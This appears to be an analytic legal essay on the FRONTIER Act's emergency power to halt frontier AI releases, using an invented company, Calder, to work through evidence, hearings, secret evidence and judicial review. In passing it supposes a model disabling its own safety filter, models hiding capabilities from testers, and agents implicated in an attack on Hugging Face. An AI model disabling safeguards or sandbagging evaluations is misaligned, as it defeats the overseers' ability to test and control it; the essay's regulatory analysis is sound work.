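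To meet the preponderance standard, the government would have had to show that the bypass probably gave users something they could not get from another public model. Anthropic's comparisons suggest that it did not, and the government has published nothing to rebut them. The clear and convincing standard would have required stronger evidence, such as independent testers using the bypass to complete a range of difficult attacks that they could not complete with weaker models.

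The first claim is easy to prove because Anthropic concedes it. A statute that allowed a halt whenever someone got past a model's filters would have supported the order even under the most demanding standard of proof. It would also cover nearly every model on the market, since Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet block every bypass. Anthropic objected in June that such a trigger would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

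A drafter could instead make the severity of the bypass part of the trigger. Anthropic is developing a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. The two sides in June disagreed about the first of these. A legislature would have to set the minimum scores itself and have someone other than the developers do the scoring, since developers would otherwise be judging their own products.

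## Writing a finding from mixed evidence

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to make the case for an order in stages and put the reasons in writing. An order as bare as the June letter to Anthropic would not meet these requirements.

Suppose an invented company, Calder, plans to open its new model, Calder 4, to the public on a Wednesday and to publish the weights about five months later. On the Monday before, an official preparing the papers for the Secretary has four pieces of evidence:

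- Government testers report that the model gave accurate advice on a difficult step in making a biological weapon.
- Calder reports that its filter on biology questions failed for six hours during a trial with outside customers. It doesn't know whether the model switched the filter off or a faulty update did.
- A Calder engineer says that colleagues got the same weapons advice weeks ago, but has no documents.
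- An intelligence agency reports, from a source it will not name, that people inside Calder know the model can help with such a weapon.

The engineer may be the agency's source.

### The only route to a halt

Section 8 would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Other statutes would not authorise such a restriction unless they expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ask a court to block any attempt to bypass section 8.

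*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, guesses that Congress wants to regain some control from the executive branch. It objects that the bill does not explain how Commerce would work with the agencies that defend networks and investigate crimes. In the Calder case, the FBI could look for a terrorist, but only Commerce could stop the release on the grounds that it risked a catastrophe.

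This exclusivity makes the written finding hard to avoid, because an official with weak evidence cannot switch to a power that requires no reasons. But the exclusivity depends on the ground for the halt. The June letter cited use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could describe Calder 4 in the same terms. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for the halt. Congress could prevent this by making section 8 exclusive for every restriction based on a model's abilities, but ordinary export controls would then have to go through an emergency procedure that doesn't suit them.

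| Step | What the Secretary decides | What must be in writing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination that the risk exists | The preliminary basis | Up to 45 days |
| Final order | A full finding that the risk exists | The facts and principal reasons, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published relevant methods | 90 days |
| Renewal | A new finding, on the facts at that time | The same as for a final order | Up to 90 days, with no limit on the number of renewals |
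| Rescission | Whether the order's own criteria are met or the risk has gone | The basis for lifting the order or refusing to | Permanent, unless a new order follows |

The bill sets no standard of proof, so the official in this example applies a higher standard at each stage to the claim that the model has the dangerous ability. The standard is reasonable belief for the provisional order, a preponderance of the evidence for the final order, and clear and convincing evidence for a renewal.

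### Day 2: the provisional order

The official should first work out which claim each piece of evidence supports. The test, the engineer and the intelligence report all bear on whether Calder 4 can give the advice. The filter failure bears on whether Calder's safeguards would hold, not on what the model can do, because a harmless model's filter can break too. Counting it as a fourth warning sign would overstate the evidence that Calder 4 can give the advice.

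The next step is to trace each item back to whoever first observed the fact. Using the same assumptions as for Monday's test, one positive result gives a 30 percent chance that the ability is real. If the engineer would be three times as likely to tell this story if it were true than if it were false, the chance rises to 56 percent. An intelligence report of the same quality would raise it to 79 percent if it came from a separate source, which is enough for clear and convincing evidence. If the report came from the engineer, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 56. The official thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so the estimate should be the average, about 67 percent.

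The agency may refuse to name its source, but the official can give it the engineer's name and ask whether to count the two accounts as one. Shared mistakes also suggest a common source. If both accounts put Calder's internal test on a day when its offices were closed, they probably come from the same person. The official should also ask whether the engineer had heard about the government's test, because if so, the engineer's account and that test are not independent either.

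The official then reports two probabilities and notes the quality of the evidence for each. The first is the 67 percent chance that the ability is real. The evidence for it is thin, because a single answer from the agency could move it to 56 or 79 percent. The second is the chance that the planned release leads to mass casualties, which the official puts at 10 percent if the ability is real, or about 7 percent overall. The evidence for this is thinner still, because the 10 percent is only a judgment.

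This is enough for a reasonable belief in the ability, so the Secretary could sign a provisional order by Wednesday. No technical assessment is necessary yet. But the Secretary must first give Calder notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent. If the Secretary skips this step, she or he must justify in writing the decision to do so. That would be hard to justify here, because the Secretary has had the evidence since Monday and so has had time to telephone Calder.

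The call might lead Calder to postpone the release voluntarily. The Secretary could accept that, but a promise is harder to enforce than an order. The Secretary also cannot go straight to a final order later, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in effect.

Calder's evidence concerns what members of the public could learn from the model, so it supports an order against public access and publication of the weights. Frightened officials will be tempted to stop everything the developer does with the model, but the evidence does not support stopping development or internal use. The bill lets the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to versions that lack specified safeguards.

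The rule on pipeline emergencies, as FindLaw reproduces it, allows an order "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard". Section 8 has no such express limit, although it requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order not needed to prevent the risk. An express limit would be better because it would apply before the order takes effect. The issue has already arisen in energy law, where two of the owners of Craig Station, a Colorado coal plant, objected in a *Request for Rehearing* that an emergency order had gone further than the asserted emergency required and had ignored reasonable alternatives.

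Unless the order provides otherwise, the bill extends it to any version that Calder later makes by retraining the model. This default could accidentally make an order too broad, because it covers even a version that has lost the dangerous ability. But it also stops a developer from escaping an order by making a trivial change, so the official should keep it and add an exception for versions that pass a stated test.

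### Day 45: the final order

The provisional order lapses on day 47, 45 days after Calder receives it, or sooner if the developer's hearing ends early. The Secretary cannot issue another on materially the same facts. This prevents a string of "temporary" orders, but it also tempts an official whose investigation is late to sign a final order on evidence that was only good enough for a provisional one. The second test therefore has to start on day 2.

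The official may also have trouble getting documents. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill provides no subpoena power, so Commerce would depend largely on what developers volunteer. But the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new post in the department, could demand the unredacted assessments that the largest developers' verifiers produce, along with the supporting material.

Suppose that by day 45 the agency has confirmed that its source was the engineer, and Calder has proved that a faulty update disabled the filter. A second team, using its own questions and graders, has also obtained the weapons advice from the model. Removing the duplicate source lowers the estimate to 56 percent, and the second team's test raises it to 91 percent. If that test had been negative, the estimate would have fallen to 22 percent, and the Secretary should have lifted the order.

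A model paragraph for the final finding might read:

> The Secretary finds that opening Calder 4 to the public, or publishing its weights, would present an imminent catastrophic risk. Two government teams, using different questions and graders, obtained accurate advice from the model on a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Neither team found that advice in public sources. A Calder engineer describes the same result. The Secretary gives no separate weight to the intelligence report, which repeats that engineer's account. The probability that the model has this ability is about 90 percent, and the evidence for that figure is good because the tests were independent. The probability that release would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident is about 9 percent. The evidence for that figure is weak because it rests on estimates from six specialists, which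 ranged from 2 to 20 percent. The advice may fail in practice, since nobody has tried it in a laboratory. The Under Secretary would allow public access through Calder's repaired filter, but the Secretary disagrees because testers got past it within three days. Calder intends to open the model as soon as it lawfully can. This order does not restrict development, internal use or access by the vetted customers listed in the annex. The restriction on public access will end when two independent teams, with ten working days each, fail to obtain the advice from a revised model. The restriction on publishing weights will end when the teams also fail after retraining a copy of that model.

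The bill would not require the sentence about the Under Secretary's disagreement. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. Leaving the sentence out would make the finding look more secure, but the Secretary gains by answering the disagreement now, because it is about whether a filter would be enough, and Calder will argue the same point.

The reasons also have to be complete when the Secretary signs. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the securities regulator had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation, because it said earlier court decisions forbade such profits. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and refused to uphold the order on grounds the regulator had not relied on. The regulator then reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

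Suppose the finding on Calder 4 had cited only the two tests, and on day 60 somebody discovered an error that invalidated both. The government's lawyers could not defend the order with the engineer's account, even if it had been in the file all along. The Secretary would have to make a new decision.

An agency can still explain a reason it has already given. The Department of Energy defended one emergency order by pointing to a reliability assessment that the order had cited. Its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to another, the Craig Station order, almost six months after the Secretary of Energy issued it. But six months is longer than a provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act would last together.

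It is better for a finding to identify the essential facts and mark the rest as support. A cautious official might instead respond to *Chenery* by listing every conceivable reason, but then nobody could tell which facts mattered.

### Day 135: renewal or release

The final order lapses on day 135 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The easiest mistake in writing that finding is to copy the previous one and change only the date.

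The federal orders keeping the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open show how a renewal can use new evidence. The Energy Department's first order, in May 2025, relied on a forecast of power shortages that summer. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that later extensions relied on operating data, including alerts from the regional grid operator on at least 40 of 69 summer days. Those records were better evidence of strain than the forecast, but they did not by themselves prove that the grid needed this plant. The same operator had approved the plant's closure in 2022 after finding no reliability problem.

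Repeated renewals can also turn an emergency power into ordinary policy. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, concludes that orders overriding the planned retirement of power plants depart significantly from past practice and have a weak legal basis. The FRONTIER Act doesn't limit the number of renewals. A limit would force Congress to decide whether long restrictions should continue, but it might also end restrictions on a model that was still dangerous. Requiring congressional approval after the second renewal would be a sensible compromise.

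By day 135, Calder has retrained the model to remove the weapons knowledge. The 91 percent estimate describes the old version, so the official needs a new one. Suppose that before testing there is an even chance the retraining failed. If two independent tests then find no weapons knowledge, the chance that the model still has it is about 5 percent. If models of this kind often hide what they can do, so that each test detects the knowledge only 40 percent of the time, the chance is 31 percent. Even 31 percent is well below a preponderance, so the Secretary should allow public access.

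The evidence about the weights is different. The testers also retrained a copy of the new version and recovered the advice within two days, which anyone with the weights could do. Calder still plans to publish the weights next month. The retraining result is clear and convincing evidence that publication would make the ability available, so the Secretary could renew the order for the weights alone if the finding also shows that publishing them would still present a catastrophic risk.

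This result is possible because the model paragraph sets two separate criteria. The bill requires the Secretary to lift an order once its stated criteria are satisfied, so if two clean tests had been enough to lift the whole order, Calder could have demanded permission to publish the weights too. A criterion such as "when the Secretary is satisfied that the model is safe" would be the opposite mistake, because Calder could never show that it had met it.

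Calder can apply for rescission at any time, without waiting for day 135, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If an application fails, the Secretary can summarily reject later ones that contain nothing substantially new. The bill does not specify who has to prove that the danger has passed. Since the Secretary must justify each renewal afresh, it would be odd to make the developer prove safety between renewals, but a drafter should settle the point.

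### Choosing the method before the emergency

If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, the full finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. In Calder's case, a published method might specify how many times each team asks the question, who grades the answers and what score counts as positive.

Unless the testing method is chosen in advance, an official can search for a test that gives the desired answer. Suppose five available tests each give a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models, and their errors are independent. A harmless model then has a 41 percent chance of failing at least one. An official who runs all five and reports only the failure presents weak evidence as strong. A developer can also mislead by reporting only the tests its model passed. Choosing the method in advance makes both kinds of selective reporting easier to detect, and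 it lets developers run the same test before they announce a release date.

Advance publication does not help if officials design the method to produce a particular result. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes an April 2025 executive order that required the Energy Department to develop a protocol for identifying power plants critical to the grid and to ensure that the protocol kept critical plants in at-risk regions. The protocol's designers therefore knew what each result would mean for a plant, though this does not prove that anyone rigged it. For AI, outside specialists should review how a method performs on old models before officials apply it to a new one.

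Critics of fixed methods rightly object that a developer can train a model to refuse the published questions without removing the underlying ability. They also point out that new models can make a test obsolete within months, so an official who must rely on last year's method may miss a danger that experts can already see. The bill would require independent verifiers to explain in their licence applications how their methods will keep pace with new technology. For the Secretary's own methods, it would require only that reports to Congress, due at least every six months, mention any changes.

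Neither objection justifies leaving the choice until the emergency. The Secretary can keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. If a model does much worse on familiar weapons questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, that is a sign its developer has trained it for the test. Each method could also expire after six months unless outside testers confirm that it still works.

However, the bill gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, because publication is optional and a Secretary who publishes none never has to prepare a technical assessment. It also lets the Secretary publish a method on day 40 and apply it on day 41. Congress should require the Secretary to publish methods for the main dangers within a year, and the assessment should use those in force before the provisional order. An official who thinks these methods are out of date could add a newer test, but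 would have to report both results and explain why the newer one deserves more weight.

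## The developer's hearing

A developer that receives a provisional order will want to contest the evidence, but the order will already be in force. The US Constitution forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of property without "due process of law", which usually means giving the owner a hearing first. Courts have long allowed exceptions when waiting could be dangerous.

### Halting first and listening later

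In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city may destroy unfit food without first hearing the owner, even if the food would keep long enough for a hearing. Chicago officials had ordered a cold-storage warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, and had stopped its business when it refused. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials' finding that the poultry was rotten would not bind the court hearing that suit.

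The Court applied the same reasoning in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) to a product that nobody claimed was dangerous. In late 1948 the government made eleven seizures of Nutrilite, a supplement of vitamins, minerals and plant extracts. Officials had found probable cause to believe that its sales booklet was misleading. An early version of the booklet had listed deafness and asthma among the ailments that Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped". The Court held that when only property is at stake, it is enough for the owner to get a hearing and a judicial decision "at some stage".

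Justice Robert Jackson dissented because the lower court had found, after a long trial, that officials brought cases in widely separated parts of the country to harass the company. The officials intended the publicity to hurt its business before any court could rule on the booklet. An AI developer could be harmed in the same way, since customers who leave during a 45-day halt may not return after the developer wins.

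In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a regulator had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him on charges of making false statements. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that an important public interest can justify acting before a hearing if there is "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The indictment gave that assurance because it came from a body independent of the regulator.

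No independent body has to approve a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary has to consult only the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints. A referral from a licensed verifier would be closer to an indictment, because the verifier does not work for the Secretary.

Courts now decide how much process is due with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. The Supreme Court held that the government could stop Eldridge's benefits before giving him a hearing, partly because the decision depended mainly on written medical reports.

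In an AI emergency, the developer may lose billions of dollars, and a mistake is quite likely if the official has only one positive test. The government also has a very strong interest in preventing mass casualties. A full hearing before the order would take weeks, but a few hours' notice would add little delay and could expose an obvious error, such as testers using the wrong version of the model. The balance therefore favours the FRONTIER Act's proposal of brief notice before a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent for notice, and a hearing afterwards.

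A developer given notice of a pending order could publish its model's weights that evening, and the bill does not address this risk. Congress could prevent this by letting the Secretary freeze a release for 48 hours while the developer responds.

### The hearing timetable

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has ten days after receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application.

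Calder, the invented company, receives its order on day 2. If it applies that day, the Secretary must decide by day 32, and the order lapses no later than day 39, seven days after the decision. If Calder waits until day 12, the decision may come as late as day 42, and the order can run until day 47. Applying early could therefore end the order eight days sooner, but it gives Calder less time to prepare.

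The Secretary cannot issue a final order while an application is undecided, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days in any case. So if the Secretary never decides, the halt ends, which is a better incentive to decide than a deadline without consequences.

The hearing concerns only the provisional order. If a second government test came back positive on day 43, the Secretary could base a final order on it without giving Calder another hearing. Calder could apply for rescission or go to court, but the final order would already be in force. A drafter could fix this by giving the developer five days to answer new evidence in writing before the Secretary signs the final order.

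The developer also gets access only to information on which the Secretary "relied". If one government team obtained the weapons advice and another failed to, a Secretary who relied only on the first result could argue that Calder has no right to see the second. In criminal cases, prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused. Changing information the Secretary "relied on" to information the Secretary "had" would create the same duty here.

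A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary, who signed the order, chooses that officer and makes the final determination. The bill doesn't say whether Calder may call or question witnesses. By contrast, the rules on suspending companies and individuals from federal programmes, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), let the suspended party present witnesses and confront the government's if important facts are genuinely in dispute. The suspending official may refer the dispute to someone else, and may then reject that person's findings only if they are arbitrary, capricious or clearly erroneous. Copying these rules would give Calder a more independent judgment on the facts while leaving the final decision with the Secretary.

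Under the same rules, a party cannot create a factual dispute with a general denial. Calder's lawyer would have to identify what was wrong with the test rather than just call it a fluke.

The AI Kill Switch Act is faster but gives the company much less protection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force throughout, and the bill sets no expiry date. It gives the company no right to see the evidence and doesn't specify who has to prove what. The company would get a hearing before the Secretary fined it for disobeying the order, but not on the order itself.

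Forty-eight hours may be too short even for a company that has all the logs. OpenAI did not trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. A better rule would let the company add evidence for two weeks and end the order if the Secretary failed to respond.

### What "adequate evidence" could mean

Federal contracting law treats "adequate evidence", the phrase that sets the Secretary's burden at the hearing, as a low standard for a temporary measure.

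In the D.C. Circuit's *Horne Brothers, Inc. v. Laird* (1972), the Navy refused a ship-repair contract to a company that the Defense Department had suspended from bidding. The court compared adequate evidence to the probable cause needed for an arrest, and required more than "uncorroborated suspicion or accusation". It let the government exclude the company for up to a month without a hearing, but said that after that the company should ordinarily have a chance to rebut the charges.

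The current purchasing rule, *9.407-1 General*, directs agencies to consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether the important allegations are corroborated, and what they can reasonably infer. Those questions would suit an AI hearing well. The definition of adequate evidence would suit one less well, because it refers to a reasonable belief that an act or omission "has occurred", while the FRONTIER Act's trigger is a forecast.

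Suppose Calder proves at the hearing that the engineer knew of no company test and was only repeating a rumour about the government's test. The intelligence report came from the same engineer, so the first government test is the only evidence left, and the chance that the ability is real falls to 30 percent. If "adequate" means a preponderance, the Secretary loses. If it has its contracting meaning, the Secretary might win, though Calder would point out that nothing now corroborates the test.

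The contracting meaning of "adequate evidence" is the more natural one, but contracting also has a higher standard. Under the rules in the eCFR, an agency can suspend a party on adequate evidence but needs a preponderance of the evidence to debar it, generally for up to three years. A suspension ends after 12 months, or 18 if a prosecutor asks for more time, unless the government has begun proceedings. The FRONTIER Act uses the adequate-evidence standard without later requiring a preponderance, even though a Secretary can renew a final order indefinitely.

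A drafter could supply both parts in two sentences:

> "Adequate evidence" means specific and credible information that supports a reasonable belief that the model has the ability described in the order. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary shall establish that ability by a preponderance of the evidence.

The Secretary would still have to explain separately why the ability creates a catastrophic risk.

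### Proof of danger or proof of safety

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but other laws on dangerous products put much of it on the company. A drug company must show through its own trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. When the EPA proposes to suspend a pesticide, it has to present a case first, but the manufacturer must ultimately persuade the decision-maker that the product should stay on sale.

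The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Under a preponderance standard, it decides only ties. Under a 75 percent standard, neither side can prove its claim when the chance that the system has a dangerous ability is between 25 and 75 percent, so the burden decides every case in that range. Much of the evidence in an emergency will leave the chance in that range.

The best argument for making the developer prove safety is that it knows the model best and can test it at the lowest cost. American law on dietary supplements shows the problem with the opposite rule. Since 1994 the government has had to prove that a supplement is unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration proposed restrictions on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004. Meanwhile, Metabolife, a leading seller, had received thousands of complaints about side effects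 but did not hand them over until 2002.

Developers object that nobody can prove a model safe. If testers ask for dangerous advice 3,000 times and never get it, they can be 95 percent confident that the model gives it less than once in 1,000 attempts. But that estimate applies only to questions like the ones they asked, and a criminal may find a different kind that works.

Licensing laws, however, do not demand proof of perfect safety. Regulators approve drugs with serious side effects, based on trials that companies can plan years in advance. A law could similarly require developers to pass published tests before releasing a model. Such a rule would answer the objection to a licensing system, but not to an emergency hearing, where a developer might learn what it has to prove too late to run the trials. Without published tests, placing the burden of proof on the developer would also let an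 official halt almost any model without evidence. The Secretary should therefore have to prove that the model has the dangerous ability.

Once the Secretary has done so, it is reasonable to expect the developer to produce evidence that its safeguards work, since it built them and holds the records. Contracting law divides the burden similarly. The agency must establish misconduct or another cause for debarment, and the company must then show that it is now responsible enough to do business with. An AI developer, however, should only have to produce the evidence, and the Secretary should still have to prove that the safeguards are inadequate.

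### When a developer withholds its tests

If a developer refuses to hand over test results or give testers access, a hearing officer could draw an adverse inference, that is, assume the missing evidence would have hurt the developer. In a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to value the missing stones as the finest that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them.

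The strength of the inference depends on why an innocent company might refuse. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Calder 4 has the dangerous ability. If 60 percent of developers with such a model would withhold their test results, but only 20 percent of other developers would, a refusal raises the chance to 56 percent. If instead 50 percent of the other developers would refuse because they fear leaks of trade secrets, the chance rises only to 34 percent. The government should therefore offer a secure way to share the results before asking anyone to draw the inference.

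The inference should also be limited to what the missing evidence would have shown. If a developer withholds tests of a filter, that is little evidence of whether the model could explain how to make a weapon without the filter. A refusal also should not replace the government's own evidence. Otherwise, an official could demand every file a company has and treat any objection as proof of danger. When a party has lost electronic records, American civil courts allow the inference only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The same rule would protect a developer that lost its logs by accident.

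Perez proposes something stronger than an adverse inference, a right for authorities and independent evaluators to enforce access to the evidence on which a stop depends. Access would be better than guessing what the evidence contains, but a dispute over access could outlast a 30-day hearing, so a law should provide for both. Neither bill mentions an adverse inference.

### Secret evidence

The government may also have evidence it does not want the developer to see. The D.C. Circuit considered this problem in two cases about the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had listed as a terrorist organisation. It held in 2001 and 2010 that the government must let the group answer the unclassified evidence before deciding, but could keep the classified evidence secret. The court did not settle whether a decision could depend critically on secret evidence.

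The D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to a business in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it. A developer facing a halt could rely on *Ralls* even if the statute gave it no right to see any evidence. But this right would help the developer very little if nearly all the evidence were classified.

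American courts sometimes avoid the problem by deciding without the secret material. The D.C. Circuit in December 2024 and the Supreme Court in January 2025 upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government had filed classified evidence, but both courts relied on the public record, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to approve of that choice. A developer could cite these decisions to argue for the same treatment, but they don't establish a right to it. Congress itself had singled out TikTok, whereas a halt depends on one official's finding, which the public record may not be enough to support.

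British courts can hold closed hearings that exclude a party and its lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss the case with that party after seeing it. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which severely restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to that level of disclosure in his discrimination claim. A court might treat a developer seeking to protect its revenue more like the officer.

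The European Union's highest court went further in *Kadi* (2013), which concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. EU judges must check that at least one reason sufficient to justify the freeze has a solid factual basis, and the authorities must supply the evidence. If evidence can't be disclosed to the person for security reasons, the judges can consider a summary and decide how much weight the undisclosed evidence deserves. The court ruled for Kadi because the authorities had produced no evidence for allegations he had denied in detail.

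The table shows what each approach would give Calder if the intelligence report were classified.

| Approach | What Calder would see | Who would test the secret part |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, read literally | The whole report | Calder |
| *People's Mojahedin* and *Ralls* | Only unclassified evidence | A judge, in private |
| British closed hearing | Perhaps the gist | A special advocate and a judge |
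| *Kadi* | The reasons and, if possible, a summary | Judges |

The report's main weakness in Calder's case is that it repeats the engineer's account. Calder could not discover this without seeing the report, and a judge reading it alone might not think to ask about its source. A special advocate who saw both accounts could ask the agency whether they came from the same person. This makes the British system more useful here than its reputation suggests, although the advocate could not ask Calder's staff whether the engineer's account was true.

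### The bill's access rule and classification

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" relied on for the order, with no exception for secrets. Elsewhere, the bill lets the Secretary redact published orders to protect national security and send Congress a classified annex. The developer would argue that Congress knew how to protect secrets and chose not to protect them in the hearing provision. The government would answer that Congress would not compel the disclosure of classified intelligence without saying so, and that the executive decides who receives it. The developer has the better reading of the text, but many judges would hesitate to order the disclosure.

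A Secretary who accepted the literal reading would have to disclose the intelligence, leave it out of the order, or give up the halt. Leaving it out is sensible if the other evidence is strong enough. But a Secretary who was persuaded by an intercepted message might be tempted to base the order on a weak test instead, and the hearing would then not examine the real reason for the order.

Besides intelligence, the rule could expose the testers' grading guide, which may contain correct instructions for the difficult step in making the weapon. It would also give the engineer's name to the employer. The rule for suspending contractors is very different. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) required agencies to describe certain suspected misconduct "without disclosing the Government's evidence". That protects sources but gives a company little to rebut.

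In *Horne Brothers*, the D.C. Circuit suggested a compromise for cases where disclosing even the minimum needed to show adequate evidence would harm substantial government interests. A senior official would have to formally determine that a hearing would cause significant injury, and a court could then inspect some of the evidence in private.

A drafter could adapt this by letting the Secretary withhold classified material, weapons instructions and the names of confidential sources, but only after giving written reasons and a summary specific enough for the developer to answer. A security-cleared lawyer for the developer would see the withheld material. A large AI company with classified government contracts should be able to find such a lawyer more easily than the People's Mojahedin could. If the Secretary could not provide an adequate summary of an essential fact, that fact could support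 a provisional order but not a final one.

For Calder, the summary might say that a person who knew about the company's internal tests reported the weapons advice in a particular week. Calder could then search its records for that week and explain what it found. But if only three people had worked on the test, Calder could also guess who had talked. In that case the Secretary should give the date only to the cleared lawyer, and Calder would have to hand over the records for the whole quarter.

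## How courts review the finding

A developer that loses at its hearing can ask a court to lift the halt. The judge, who will usually know less about AI than either side, reviews the official's finding instead of making a new one. Both bills restrict when and how a judge may review the finding.

### The review clauses

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary instead lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court can review it. An official with weak evidence could therefore stop a release for six weeks without defending the decision in court.

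The bill makes one exception, for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Calder could therefore argue that Congress may not create such a power. The exception much less clearly covers a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish Calder for criticising the government, because that claim challenges a single order. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a gay employee dismissed by the CIA, the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. A judge might rely on that case to read the exception broadly, but adding the words "or an order issued under it" would be safer.

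After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a ruling. The judge may suspend or set aside the order "only if" the court "determines" that it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Normally a judge can pause a government decision if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The bill seems to require the judge to decide the case before pausing the order, and a 90-day order may have expired by then.

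A developer that disobeys an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and can't defend itself by arguing that the final order was invalid. Wilful violations, including those of a provisional order that no judge has examined, can also bring up to ten years in prison. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors rely on a deportation order to prove a crime when the defendants had never had a real chance of judicial review. An executive charged with defying a provisional order would have a strong argument based on that case.

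The AI Kill Switch Act offers a company a weaker internal appeal but quicker access to a judge.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| First court | District court in Washington | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Earliest challenge | After a final order | As soon as the order is issued |
| Latest challenge | Not stated | 60 days after the order |
| Test | Arbitrary, capricious or unlawful | Not stated |
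| Pausing the order | Only on a ruling that it is unlawful | Not stated, so probably the usual test |
| Speed | As fast as possible | Not stated |

When a statute sets no standard of review, courts use the one in the Administrative Procedure Act. For a decision like this one, the test is again whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. The two bills therefore differ much more on timing than on how closely a judge would review the order.

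### Judges and uncertain science

Two of the judges who upheld the leaded-petrol rule in *Ethyl* disagreed about how courts should review scientific evidence. David Bazelon thought that review of such evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to ensure that the agency had disclosed its evidence and answered its critics, so that scientists and the public could judge the result. Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency reasoned sensibly, because Congress gives agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts will check them.

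In Calder's case, a judge following Bazelon would ask whether Calder saw the test results and had a chance to reply. A judge following Leventhal would also read the results and might notice that both teams used the same grading guide.

The Supreme Court has since adopted parts of both approaches. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), it barred courts from inventing procedures that Congress had not required, which removed Bazelon's main tool. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), it upheld a nuclear regulator's instruction to assume, when licensing power plants, that buried waste would never leak. It did so partly because the regulator had openly discussed the uncertainty and used cautious estimates elsewhere. The Court said that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

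Eighteen days later, in the *State Farm* case, the Court ruled against an agency that had abandoned a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers had planned to install belts that drivers could detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. But it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A Secretary who never considered letting the public use Calder 4 through a repaired filter would make the same mistake.

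The Supreme Court has recently been strict with an agency in one case and deferential in another. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it voted five to four to pause a plan to reduce air pollution from 23 states. The majority thought the EPA had not properly answered critics who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, as 12 soon did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that the critics had barely raised the point and that the EPA's method probably did not depend on the number of states. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges not to scrutinize a 3,600-page environmental study of a Utah railway so closely, and to accept agency choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". That case concerned a law that only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so it is weaker support for deferring to an order that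 takes a product off the market.

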